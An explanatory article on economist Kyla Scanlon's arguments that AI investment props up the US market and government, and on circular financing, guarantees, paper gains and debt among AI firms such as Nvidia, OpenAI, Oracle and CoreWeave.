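# Kyla Scanlon on the AI bubble debate and circular financing among AI firms

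## Scanlon's view that AI now carries the market and the economy

Kyla Scanlon is an American economic commentator who explains markets to a general audience in a newsletter, short videos and newspaper essays. According to Penguin Random House's author page, *Kyla Scanlon*, she started out trading options and selling cars. She then made whiteboard videos and comedy skits about economics, often dressed as Jerome Powell of the Federal Reserve. She coined the word "vibecession", as Adamczyk and Abrams reported in *Gen Z’s favorite economist is 27-year-old TikTok star Kyla Scanlon* (2024). It describes a period when people feel much worse about the economy than the statistics would suggest. Her book, *In This Economy? How Money and Markets Really Work*, argues that people have good reasons to feel that way. Current Affairs' *Why People Feel Rotten About The Economy* lists the costs of housing,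 healthcare and child care among those reasons. She now writes monthly for New York Times Opinion, contributes to CNN and is working on a second book.

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, technology companies have spent heavily on AI. Much of the money is capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets, in this case mainly data centers, chips and power supply. The biggest spenders are the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that rent out AI chips and often borrow to buy them. Share prices have risen along with the spending, and so has the worry that the boom is a bubble. Deals among Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle have added to that worry because money in such deals can pass from a supplier to a customer and back.

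In an asset bubble, prices are far higher than the assets' future earnings can justify. Arguments about an AI bubble often conflate three claims: that shares in AI companies cost too much, that companies are building more data centers than customers will pay to use, and that the technology does not work. Each can be true without the others. The internet worked, but people who bought leading internet shares in early 2000 still lost money. A company can fill every data center it builds and still disappoint shareholders who bought at prices that only even faster growth could justify.

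Scanlon touches on all three claims, but she mainly argues that the American economy, and lately the American government, depends on AI so heavily that whether AI shares are priced correctly is almost secondary.

### From three Americas to one

Scanlon (2025) published "How AI, Healthcare, and Labubu Became the American Economy" on 7 August 2025, with the subtitle "The Three Americas and aspirational displacement". The three Americas are AI, healthcare, and speculation. The mascot for speculation is Labubu, a collectible toy that the Chinese company Pop Mart sells in mystery boxes. Scanlon compares the country to a bicycle that still moves although its gears no longer connect, in passages that Zeigler (2025) quoted in *The Meme Economy Timing Signal*.

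Healthcare and social assistance supplied 75% of new jobs, by Scanlon's figure, so most job growth was in essential but underfunded care for an aging population. The rewards of the AI boom went elsewhere, she argues, and people who could not share in them bought memecoins (cryptocurrencies built on a joke) and mystery boxes, which let them feel they were taking part. She says the United States offers "nothing more than AI and various types of gambling and volatile tariffs" (a line interfluidity quoted), while China offers scientific progress and a future people can believe in.

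Zeigler thought he could confirm the link between exclusion and speculation using Perscient, a database that tracks themes in the media. He reported that stories about young Americans being shut out reliably appear some months before stories about a "degenerate economy". This evidence is weak because the only sequence he dates is in the opposite order, since speculation stories spiked in 2021 and the exclusion stories came in 2024. Counts of news stories also measure what journalists find interesting, which may have little to do with why people buy memecoins.

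Scanlon's August essay included a graph of OpenAI usage, with a drop that she linked to the school calendar. A reader pointed out in the comments that the data came from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests on to various AI models. Most of the drop came from a single model, o4-mini, and the reader thought the most likely cause was one large customer switching to another model or provider. If so, the graph is weak evidence about general demand for AI. Scanlon replied to several other commenters, but no reply from her appears under this comment. The correction removes one sign of weak demand but doesn't affect the essay's argument about jobs and exclusion.

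Scanlon's "AI Is the Market, and the Market Is the Government", published on 8 October 2025, describes a changed situation in which AI holds the rest of the market and the economy together. The blogger Rosano (2025) and a social media user who posts as halalmoney copied out its central passages, whose reasoning is roughly as follows.

Scanlon argues that AI absorbs more and more capital until it is both the stock market and the economy. While portfolios rise, voters stay fairly calm. Their calm lowers the extra return investors demand for political risk, which pushes share prices up again. The administration draws power from this calm, so it protects the companies that produce it. Scanlon describes the administration as "borrowing confidence from the AI bubble". She used to think the stock market was ignoring politics, but now regards it as a political actor that can give a government legitimacy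 or take it away.

Scanlon treats the rising gold price as a sign that the arrangement is shaky. Gold and shares were both rising, and she thinks investors looking at the same facts had split into two groups, one convinced that AI overrides every other problem and the other convinced that something basic is breaking. She cites the strategist Viktor Shvets, who thinks people are buying gold to protect themselves against what technology is doing to society. But gold also rises when central banks buy it or when investors expect interest rates to fall, so the rally is weak evidence for her view.

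Scanlon also writes in the October essay that AI still lacks enough demand, since training the leading models will probably cost billions of dollars and only a small fraction of people pay for the services. This is a claim about overbuilding, and the number of paying individuals is a poor test of it because one business customer can be worth thousands of subscribers. She also complains that AI was supposed to end "slop" and has produced more of it, which is a claim about the quality of the tools people were using in 2025. The word "bubble" is a claim about prices. She does not separate these three claims, and rejecting one would not refute the whole essay, though a reader could easily think so. The loop she describes from share prices to political calm requires only that prices are high and that a fall would hurt.

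### How much of the growth is AI

The claim that "AI is the economy" can be checked against the national accounts. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025, the highest of the widely repeated figures. A Financial Times article quoted in NextDraft's *Chips and Dips* put AI investment at 40% of growth that year and added that some analysts thought the true share was higher. The New York Times' *The A.I. Boom Is Masking Trump's Policy Blunders* estimated that growth in 2025 might have been about 1% without the AI investments and would probably be almost twice that with them.

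These shares look more dramatic than they are, partly because growth measures how much spending changes rather than how large it is. AI's contribution to growth, in percentage points, is the rise in AI investment divided by the previous period's GDP. Its share of growth is that contribution divided by total growth, so the share can be huge when total growth is small. Consumers spend far more than AI companies do, but by one count in 2025, AI spending was adding more to growth than all consumer spending because it was rising so much faster.

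Imports make a larger difference. GDP is the sum

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M),

where C is consumption, I investment, G government purchases, X exports and M imports. Suppose a company builds a data center for $10 billion and $6 billion of that pays for chips made abroad. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion, the part that Americans produced. A calculation that looks only at the investment line credits AI with the full $10 billion.

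AI investment also displaces other spending. Electricians, grid connections and loans that go to data centers are not available for factories or apartment blocks, and a company that buys AI chips may put off other purchases. Some of that spending would have happened without the boom, so subtracting AI investment from GDP understates how well the economy would have done.

Estimates that try to isolate AI's support for demand are much lower. Bivens put the contribution of capex to growth at 0.35 percentage points, and called even that estimate aggressive, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, a presentation for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. If growth in 2025 was a little under 2%, the Financial Times's 40% is about three quarters of a point, or roughly twice Bivens's estimate. Imports equal to half of the counted spending would close that gap, before any allowance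 for substitution. Furman's 92% is harder to compare because it covers only half a year and a category that includes ordinary office computers and software.

On these numbers, capex supplied less than a fifth of growth. That is a large share for one kind of spending, but most growth came from elsewhere. Scanlon's own August figure supports this conclusion. If three quarters of new jobs were in healthcare and social assistance, most hiring was in a part of the economy that AI investment barely touched.

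Bivens's estimate of the wealth effect helps her case, however. He estimates that this effect, the change in household spending that follows a change in the value of what households own, contributed a further 0.65 points, again on aggressive assumptions. Together the two channels come to about one point, which is close to the New York Times estimate, but most of it comes from share prices instead of construction. In a separate briefing, Bivens calls the wealth effect the bigger support for spending so far, and the more fragile one. Scanlon's October argument also depends on portfolios, so it fits his estimate better than it fits the 92% figure that people usually quote in support of views like hers.

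The growth shares above are for 2025 and don't apply to later years. If AI capex rose by the same amount again but housing or consumer spending picked up, AI capex would account for a smaller share of growth.

The claim that AI carries the stock market has stronger support. AI companies accounted for 80% of the gains in US stocks in 2025 up to early October, according to the Financial Times article. The New York Times essay attributed nearly 60% of the gains in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, to seven technology companies. AI Now Institute's *Is the AI bubble too big to fail* attributes 60% of the index's returns for the year to four companies: Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Broadcom.

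The figures differ partly because they cover different groups of companies and different dates. Companies whose prices fall also subtract from the total gain, so a small group of winners can account for as much of it as a larger group that includes some losers. A steadier measure is the technology industry's share of the index's total value, which rose from 22% in late 2022 to about a third in late 2025. An ordinary index fund now holds a good deal of AI stock, even if its owner never chose to invest in AI.

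### Why Washington is tied to the boom

Like Scanlon, Sarin (2025) saw a political use for the boom. *The AI boom is masking real problems in the US economy*, published the same day as the October essay, describes a pattern in which the administration does something outlandish, economists (Sarin among them) warn of deep risks, and the economy seems to carry on. The article reprints the New York Times essay, which argues that AI gives the administration room to persist with bad policies. Its examples are tariffs back near the levels announced in April 2025, the vice president's call for a say in interest rate decisions, and the dismissal of the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report.

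Sarin's argument covers the half of Scanlon's loop in which a strong market gives the government more freedom to act. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy organization, addresses the other half, in which the government protects the market. In the AI Now Institute's *Did Sam Altman accidentally admit that the AI bubble is here*, Kak describes the government as "almost committing to underwrite this market no matter what". But she points to a different motive, citing the administration's AI Action Plan, which presents the race to build the most advanced models as an existential contest with China.

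The two motives predict different behavior. A government that backs AI to beat China should keep doing so after a crash, perhaps with more money. One that backs it to keep voters calm has good reason to watch share prices, but much less reason to continue its support once those voters have lost their savings. Both motives could be at work, and Scanlon's account does not rule out the first.

The weakest step in Scanlon's loop is the one about public confidence. According to a reader's summary beneath Zeigler's article, she noted in a late 2025 Bloomberg interview that consumer sentiment was near record lows while spending held up, mainly thanks to the wealthiest Americans. She was also watching a rise in car loan defaults. That is another vibecession, or something worse, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that rising markets keep the public content. The loop still holds if "public confidence"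 means the confidence of people who own a lot of shares. But then the administration is borrowing confidence from a fairly small group, which makes it much harder to defend the claim that the market confers democratic legitimacy.

Scanlon's newsletter titles from late October 2025 to March 2026 shift to speculation: "the casino economy", "Everyone is Gambling and No One is Happy", "How Speculation and Nostalgia Became the Economy". AI appears only once, in a subtitle. She apparently stayed with her August theme, that people gamble because they feel shut out, longer than with her October theme of AI as government.

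Soltys (2026), in *Kyla Scanlon on why AI dominates the stock market*, reports Scanlon saying on an October 2026 podcast that President Trump has given AI companies the green light to drive the economy with impunity. In her statement a year earlier, it was investors who gave permission to the government. The two statements describe two sides of one bargain, though the later one places more responsibility on the White House. She also said more about debt and described a slow deflation as the consensus view.

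Her tone about the technology had also softened. She objected to describing AI as a job-killing robot when "it could be just a complement to humans", though she still worried about what its adoption does to young workers. Soltys adds that making AI a complement might require holding the leading AI companies accountable. If Scanlon's 2025 account is right, Washington is poorly placed to do that. She was following Pope Leo XIV on the subject.

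## How the interlocking deals among AI firms work

Scanlon comments most directly on these deals in four sentences of *It Is Trump’s Casino Economy Now. You’ll Probably Lose*, a New York Times essay from 26 October 2025. She writes that AI companies are spending much of their money on one another. She describes the best-known deal, between Nvidia and OpenAI, as "kind of like Nvidia paying themselves $100 billion for their own product". She does not mention Oracle, AMD or CoreWeave, or explain how any of the companies account for the money. She presents the deal as one example of a wider gambling habit, along with tariffs and memecoins.

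In *Waving the AI bubble red flags*, Soltys (2026) put circular financing first among the warning signs, but he and his co-host chose those signs before they interviewed Scanlon. His summary of her interview mentions debt but not circular financing. The detailed arguments about these deals come mostly from other people.

### What makes a deal circular

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer who spends the money, directly or through other companies, on the supplier's products. It overlaps with vendor financing, in which a seller gives a buyer a loan, a guarantee or an investment so that the buyer can purchase its goods. For example, a carmaker might lend a family the money to buy one of its cars. This rarely worries anyone, because the family repays the loan from wages that don't depend on the carmaker, and the carmaker can repossess the car if the family stops paying.

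Many industries use some vendor financing (Fortune, 2025). It can go wrong even when everyone is honest, and in *Circular Financing*, Tunguz (2025) compares Nvidia with Lucent, which lent heavily to its customers in the telecom boom. The AI deals are riskier than car loans because they involve a few enormous customers, some of which lose money. The supplier also often takes shares instead of a promise of repayment, so its return depends on the customer's value, which depends partly on the computing power the supplier is helping it buy.

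In fraudulent round-tripping, by contrast, two companies buy things they don't want from each other. If one pays $50 million for software and the other pays $50 million back for advertising, both report $50 million in sales without having done any real business. The investor Michael Burry, who is betting against Nvidia's shares, has compared the company's support for its customers with Enron's practices, according to Global Finance's *AI’s Financial Circle Game*. That comparison goes too far on the public evidence. Enron hid debts in partnerships that most investors knew little about, while Nvidia publicly announced its plan for OpenAI, and its customers receive working chips that they use.

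The better objection is that a real sale can still be a poor guide to future sales. Todd Castagno of Morgan Stanley has warned that such deals can inflate demand and valuations without creating economic value, as Quartz reported.

### From Nvidia to OpenAI to Oracle and back

On 22 September 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. The announcement was based on a letter of intent, according to *The NVIDIA &lt;-&gt; OpenAI Circular-Funding Web* (2026), an anonymous compilation of deal terms. Nvidia would invest $10 billion for each gigawatt of data center capacity that OpenAI built with its chips, up to ten gigawatts. The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can draw. OpenAI in turn committed to filling the sites with millions of Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Nvidia Fuel $1 Trillion AI Market With Circular Deals* (2025).

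No cash changed hands when the deal was announced, and Nvidia earned no revenue from the announcement. Nvidia would have invested in stages as the data centers were built, and recorded the OpenAI shares it received as an asset. It would have reported revenue separately, when it delivered chips. Nvidia could therefore invest $10 billion without reducing its profit, then increase its profit when the same money came back as payment for chips.

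Nvidia's money would have covered only part of the cost of the chips, however. *Circular thinking* cites a calculation by the analyst Pierre Ferragu that Nvidia would invest $10 billion for every $35 billion of chips OpenAI bought. In effect, OpenAI would pay 71% in cash and 29% in its own shares. OpenAI would also have to pay for buildings and power. Evans (2025) put the total cost of the ten gigawatts at $500 billion to $600 billion, so Nvidia would have supplied at most a fifth. Scanlon's description fits Nvidia's $100 billion fairly well, but it leaves out the shares Nvidia would have received and the much larger sum OpenAI would have had to find elsewhere.

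OpenAI signed a purchase commitment with Oracle, agreeing to buy $300 billion of cloud computing over five years. As scenarica explains in *The Roundabout*, almost none of that was revenue when the companies signed. Oracle counts the contract in its backlog, the total of signed orders it has yet to fill, and reports revenue only as it supplies the computing. But investors see the backlog at once, and it can raise Oracle's share price years before most of the cash arrives.

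Oracle has to buy chips before it can supply anything. Forgash and Ghosh reported in Bloomberg that it was spending billions on Nvidia chips for the OpenAI data centers. Nvidia books each sale when it delivers the chips, while Oracle spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them. Nvidia therefore gets its revenue before Oracle does. OpenAI's customers must eventually pay for everything, and much of their money comes last.

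This order also determines who would lose if OpenAI could not pay. Nvidia would keep the money for chips it had already delivered. Oracle would have half-empty data centers and still owe whatever it had borrowed to build them.

Nvidia's investment in OpenAI helps fund OpenAI's payments to Oracle only indirectly. The investment came on top of the Oracle contract, as Evans notes, and was meant for a separate ten gigawatts of capacity. But an investor who pays for one of OpenAI's projects leaves the company with more cash for the others. Diagrams of the loop usually oversimplify this by showing the same dollars going from Nvidia to OpenAI to Oracle and back to Nvidia.

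The $100 billion figure made the loop famous, but Nvidia probably never paid any of that money on the original terms. Marcus, in *Is the Great AI meltdown imminent?*, quotes a press report that the deal "appears to have evaporated over a weekend". Nvidia instead invested $30 billion in OpenAI's shares as part of its February 2026 funding round.

### Guarantees, warrants and shares

Nvidia's next big deal with OpenAI used a guarantee. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% in a morning in July 2026 on news that it might back almost $250 billion of obligations for an OpenAI data center project. DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) was still discussing that figure in early August, and warned of a domino effect if the boom ended. The agreement the companies signed on 17 August was much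 smaller, with Nvidia's obligation capped at $105 billion, according to Hong (2026) in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*.

SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build the campus in Pike County, Ohio, and OpenAI will rent it for up to 20 years. Nvidia will support some of the lease and power payments and guarantee the value of parts of the finished site if OpenAI defaults. Lenders can rely partly on Nvidia's finances instead of OpenAI's, which should make it easier for SB Energy to borrow. Nvidia will be the only chip supplier for the first phase and is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

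Nvidia estimates that each gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion, so the full eight-gigawatt campus would cost $400 billion to $480 billion. The guarantee equals about a quarter of that. Nvidia may never have to pay any of it. But OpenAI is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, so Nvidia would have to pay when its own chip sales were probably falling.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disputes that the financing is circular. He says Nvidia is securing long-lived sites, which OpenAI can upgrade with each new generation of chips. That explains why Nvidia wants the campus, but not why the developer needs Nvidia's help to finance it.

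In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy up to six gigawatts of chips, worth tens of billions of dollars, from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips. In exchange, OpenAI gets warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, for up to 10% of AMD. The price is a penny a share, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*. Evans thought the stake might be worth $75 billion, and noted that OpenAI has to meet a series of targets to collect it.

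This amounts to a discount on the chips. AMD hands over no cash, but its other shareholders pay for the discount by owning a smaller part of the company. If the deal raises AMD's share price, OpenAI can sell some of its AMD shares and spend the proceeds on AMD chips, so that stock market investors pay for part of the order.

In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest about $15 billion in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic will spend about $30 billion, twice what it receives, on Microsoft's cloud and Nvidia's chips. Microsoft also buys Anthropic's models, as Goldman (2025) observed in *The loopification of AI is making me dizzy*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the companies would increasingly be "customers of each other".

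CoreWeave is in a similar position. Nvidia owns about 5% of the company and sells it chips. CoreWeave's biggest customer is Microsoft, which is an investor in OpenAI. Someone who buys shares in several of these companies to spread risk may still be relying on the same few AI labs.

### The same deal with two endings

An invented example shows why these deals are hard to judge while in progress. A chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab in exchange for shares. The lab spends all $10 billion on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of profit. It has its $10 billion back, has spent $3 billion on manufacturing, and owns a stake it values at $10 billion.

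Suppose running the chips costs the lab $4 billion over their lifetime. If outside customers pay the lab $15 billion, it has $11 billion left, enough to replace the chips without more money from the chipmaker. If they pay only $3 billion, the lab can't cover its running costs, and the chipmaker cuts the value of its stake to $1 billion.

| Chipmaker's results, in billions of dollars | Customers pay $15 billion | Customers pay $3 billion |
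|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue from the chips | 10 | 10 |
| Profit on the chips | 7 | 7 |
| Later loss on the stake | 0 | 9 |
| Overall gain or loss | +7 | −2 |

The first two rows are the same, so nobody can tell from the chipmaker's early sales which outcome will follow. That depends on how much outside customers pay the lab.

The chipmaker's shareholders could lose far more than the overall loss of $2 billion. If investors value the company at 20 times its annual profit and expect the lab to order again every year, $7 billion of profit adds $140 billion to its market value. Most of that could disappear when the lab stops ordering.

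### Profits from rising stakes

The deals also affect reported profits by changing the value of the shares that companies hold in AI firms. Alphabet and Amazon own parts of Anthropic, and Nvidia owns shares in several AI companies. Suppose a company owns 10% of a lab worth $100 billion, and the lab then sells a few new shares at a price that values it at $300 billion. The company's stake rises from $10 billion to almost $30 billion. Accounting rules generally require the company to report the increase as income, even though it hasn't sold any of its shares.

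Amazon recorded one such gain of $9.5 billion on Anthropic in a single quarter of 2025, as IEEE ComSoc's *AI is more than a bubble; it’s a data center debt bomb* (2025) noted. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia together reported $69.2 billion of income from outside their normal operations, much of it paper gains. This income raised the S&P 500's total earnings by about 12%.

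A supplier that buys into a lab at a higher price can therefore create a profit for all the earlier shareholders, possibly including itself. Companies report these gains separately from operating profit, so investors can subtract them, but people who look only at total earnings will overestimate how much the companies make from their businesses. If the labs' value fell, the gains would turn into losses. The market has repriced Anthropic's shares every trading day since the company listed them in November 2026.

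### How much outside customers pay

Nvidia's recent results are good evidence against the idea that it is mostly funding its own sales. In November 2026, it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of which, or roughly $108 billion, came from data centers. Even if OpenAI spent all of Nvidia's $30 billion on Nvidia chips, and Anthropic did the same with the full $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia, the total would be about a tenth of a year's data center sales at that rate.

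Scarce chips make the defense stronger. A company that can already sell every chip it makes gains few extra sales by funding a customer, though it gains some say over who gets them. It may have other reasons for investing. *Circular thinking* suggests the original deal would have made OpenAI more dependent on Nvidia and less inclined to build its own chips. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, and it kept more than half of the latest quarter's revenue as net profit, although some of that profit may be paper gains. A company struggling to find buyers would have trouble matching those results. But the first part of the Ohio campus is due in 2028, and chips may not be scarce by then.

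The labs' revenue is also growing quickly. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its securities filing. OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). This growth weakens the doubts about demand that Scanlon raised in October 2025, when she also pointed out that Perplexity, an AI search company, was giving away a browser that had cost $200 a month.

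Some of this revenue still comes from companies that are part of the circular deals. Microsoft pays Anthropic for models, and OpenAI has invested in startups that build services on OpenAI's models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full and OpenAI does not.

The bigger problem is the labs' spending commitments. Together the labs took in $27 billion in the quarter, about a quarter of Nvidia's data center sales, though the comparison is rough because hyperscalers also buy chips for their own products and for other cloud customers. The gap is clearer at OpenAI, whose Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, according to The Wall Street Journal. It also had an adjusted operating loss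 of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so it was spending about two dollars for every dollar it took in.

Anthropic came much closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million. But it has about $895 billion of future spending commitments, equal to 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Both labs are counting on much more growth. Until that growth comes, investors and lenders will have to cover whatever the labs and their cloud suppliers cannot pay.

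## Borrowed money and the comparison with the dot-com years

Soltys summarized Scanlon's view in her October 2026 interview as being that borrowing for data centers could turn out badly, depending on how much the companies borrow and from whom. He gives no figures for either condition. Both are sensible tests, because the amount borrowed limits how much can go unpaid, and the choice of lender determines who takes the loss.

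### How much

Bahure, in *The economics of the AI boom*, estimates that big technology companies paid for essentially all of the AI build-out with their own cash as recently as 2023, but that their cash will cover only about 60% of its $786 billion cost in 2026. Corporate bonds supply another 22%, and the remaining 18% comes from private lenders and from separate companies whose debts stay off the technology companies' books. Bahure acknowledges that this split is rough.

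In late 2025 Morgan Stanley expected big technology companies to spend about $3 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2028, with their own cash covering half, according to Michigan Public's *Here's why concerns about an AI bubble are bigger than ever*. That estimate now looks low, because by May 2026 the bank expected Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend about $800 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027 (FXStreet, 2026). Adding the roughly $400 billion that four of them planned to spend in 2025 brings the total to $2.3 trillion before counting 2028. The comparison is loose, since the newer figures cover all capex, including Amazon's warehouses. If Bahure is right, cash has covered slightly more than Morgan Stanley expected, but cash flow would have to grow by more than a third in 2027 to keep its share at 60%.

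According to IESE Insight, capex in 2026 will take almost all of the hyperscalers' combined operating cash flow, the cash their ordinary business brings in. The combined figure understates their need to borrow, because Microsoft's spare cash doesn't fund Oracle's spending, and the companies also pay dividends and buy back shares. Only Microsoft will have much operating cash left after capex. Alphabet and Meta will have a little, Amazon will probably spend more than its operations bring in, and Oracle will spend about twice what its operations bring in.

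Oracle is the weak spot. In late 2025 it issued $18 billion of bonds and took out a $38 billion private loan, and the cost of insuring its debt against default more than doubled within months, according to IEEE ComSoc. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $23.7 billion in fiscal 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, Patterson and Mallaby said that S&P cut Oracle's credit rating in July 2026 to one notch above junk. Mallaby added that Oracle is becoming the largest nonfinancial borrower in the index of high-grade corporate bonds. Further cuts could push it out of that index, and funds allowed to hold only high-grade bonds would then have to sell Oracle's.

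The other hyperscalers have much stronger finances. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft began the boom with little debt, and Mallaby says they still borrow less, relative to earnings, than the typical company in the S&P 500. But their borrowing has grown very quickly. PIMCO, a large bond investor, counted $136 billion of bonds issued by hyperscalers in 2026 through about May, more than in all of 2025, and another $58 billion issued by data center projects.

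The debt market then tightened. AI companies worldwide issued $113 billion of debt in June 2026 but only $23 billion in September, according to *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026). Parekh expects the data centers to be built anyway, but more slowly. Less borrowing now means smaller losses later, but it hurts any company that planned to repay old loans with new ones.

Some of the largest figures in this debate aren't debt, including Anthropic's $895 billion of spending commitments, which are mostly for computing and infrastructure. A borrower has already received money and must repay it with interest, but under a purchase commitment Anthropic pays for computing as its suppliers deliver it. It would generally owe nothing for a data center that a supplier never built. The two sides can also renegotiate, although a buyer who walks away usually owes damages.

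The danger comes when a supplier borrows against a customer's promise to pay. Suppose a lab agrees to pay a cloud company $50 billion over five years, and the cloud company borrows $30 billion to build the data center. The debt is $30 billion, and adding the two figures would count the same data center twice. But if the lab fails, the cloud company still owes the $30 billion.

Leases are closer to debt, because a tenant who has signed a long lease on an unfinished building may have few ways out, even though it doesn't yet report a debt. PIMCO found $822 billion of future lease obligations in the hyperscalers' filings. Mallaby cited a Wall Street Journal estimate that nine technology companies had about $3 trillion of AI-related commitments off their balance sheets.

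### From whom

The investors who buy the hyperscalers' bonds could often buy government bonds instead. Meta pays about 0.4 percentage points more than the Treasury on a medium-term bond, and 1.4 to 1.8 points more on a 40-year bond. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested that AI companies issue fewer long-term bonds, because those bonds compete with the government's own. Mallaby blames federal deficits far more than AI for high interest rates, and the size of the Treasury market, almost $32 trillion, supports his view. Still, the dispute complicates Scanlon's picture of an administration that protects AI companies, because the government wants them to keep spending but also wants to borrow from the same investors.

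Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets, is harder to follow. These lenders expanded after the 2008 financial crisis, when banks pulled back. Axios' *How growing credit risk could pop the AI bubble* (2025) explains that when a separate company owes the debt, it can be hard to know whether the technology company, the lender or the lender's own investors would bear a loss. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* argues that investors have worried too much about private loans to software companies, which many funds disclose, and too little about the less visible loans for chips and data centers.

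Meta's data center in Louisiana is the best-known example. Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital used a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns one project and carries its debt. Meta owns 20% of the vehicle. Blue Owl took out a $27 billion loan for the site, and Meta's rent supports the repayments. Michigan Public reported that Meta gets all the computing power, but the loan doesn't appear on its balance sheet. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said that Enron made such vehicles notorious, but that today's companies aren't hiding them.

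If Meta leaves and the data center goes unused, Meta must pay Blue Owl billions of dollars for the site's value. In a hypothetical case, a financing vehicle builds a $10 billion site with $8 billion of debt and $2 billion from its owners. The tenant leaves when the vehicle still owes $7 billion, and the site sells for only $4 billion. The owners get nothing, and the lenders lose $3 billion. If the tenant has guaranteed a value of $7 billion, it pays the $3 billion difference and the lenders lose nothing.

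The lenders in Louisiana are therefore relying mostly on Meta's advertising business, which is fairly safe. An interviewer for The Capitol Forum said that Blue Owl has since run into considerable financial trouble, but that alone would not stop Meta from paying rent.

Lenders elsewhere have less protection. Some borrowers have asked private lenders for more than the cost of building a data center, and one asked for 150%, according to Fortune (2025). A developer with none of its own money in a building has little to lose by abandoning it. Some borrowers also use securitization, in which financiers divide the debt into slices of differing risk and sell them to insurers and pension funds. The firm that approved a loan may have no stake in it by the time the tenant leaves.

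CoreWeave signs a customer before it buys chips, then borrows against the contract. Mallaby thinks this is safer than it looks, because a customer such as Amazon or Google would have to keep paying even if demand for AI fell. Lenders seem to trust the contracts more than they trust CoreWeave itself. The company pays about 7% on 96% of its debt, mainly because most of its customers have top credit ratings. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that buyers of CoreWeave's plain bonds, which fund its next data centers, want 15% to 16%. On $1 billion of debt, the higher rate adds at least $80 million a year in interest.

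A lender's risk also depends on how quickly the chips lose value and how the loan is repaid. Mallaby says used AI chips sell for about half their original price after three years. Suppose a company borrows $100 million for five years to buy chips. If it repays the loan in equal yearly amounts, it owes $40 million after three years and the chips are worth $50 million, so selling them would cover the debt. If the chips are worth only $20 million by then, the lender could lose $20 million. If the company pays only interest until the last year, it still owes the full $100 million after three years, and the lender could lose $50 million even if the chips are worth $50 million.

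People disagree widely about how long the chips last. The economist Servaas Storm warns that they could be economically obsolete within two or three years. Tunguz cites an estimate attributed to an unnamed Google engineer that heavily used chips last one to three years. Microsoft and Google spread the cost of their equipment over six years, up from about three before 2020. Amazon went back from six years to five in 2025. Patterson has heard that older chips can run less advanced models, but also that constant use may wear out a cheap component and leave the whole chip worthless. Resale prices are better evidence than these opinions because buyers actually paid them, though they did so during a shortage.

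Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, joined Patterson and Mallaby and argued that the lenders are much sturdier than the banks of 2008. Lehman Brothers and similar firms had leverage of more than 30, so a fall of about 3% in the value of their assets could ruin them. The law limits business development companies, a common kind of private credit fund, to leverage of two. A fund that owes twice its own capital would fail only if its assets fell by a third. Insurers fund their loans with annuities that run for 20 or 30 years, so customers can't suddenly demand their money back.

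Apollo is a private credit lender, so Sløk has an interest in this argument. His arithmetic is sound but leaves out one layer of borrowing. According to Tunguz, the special purpose vehicles that borrow from these lenders typically get 70% to 90% of their funding from debt. A fairly small fall in the value of a data center can therefore wipe out its owners' investment and start to cause losses for the fund that lent to them.

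### The comparison with the dot-com bust

Soltys does not report Scanlon comparing the AI boom with the dot-com years, though many others do. Jerome Powell rejected the comparison in October 2025, according to Fortune's *Powell says that, unlike the dotcom boom, AI spending isn’t a bubble* (2025). People who make it usually lump together internet startups, which mostly sold shares, and telecom companies, which mostly borrowed. The telecom companies are the better match for AI debt. They invested more than $500 billion in the five years after the Telecommunications Act of 1996, according to Quartz (2026).

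Sløk expects the AI build-out to become larger, relative to the economy, than the fiber-optic build-out of the dot-com years. He says spending on fiber rose from about 0.5% of GDP to 1.2% over several years, and that a modest recession followed. Spending on data centers was about 1% of GDP in August 2026, and he expects it to peak at around 3%. If it rises faster and further than spending on fiber did, it can also fall further.

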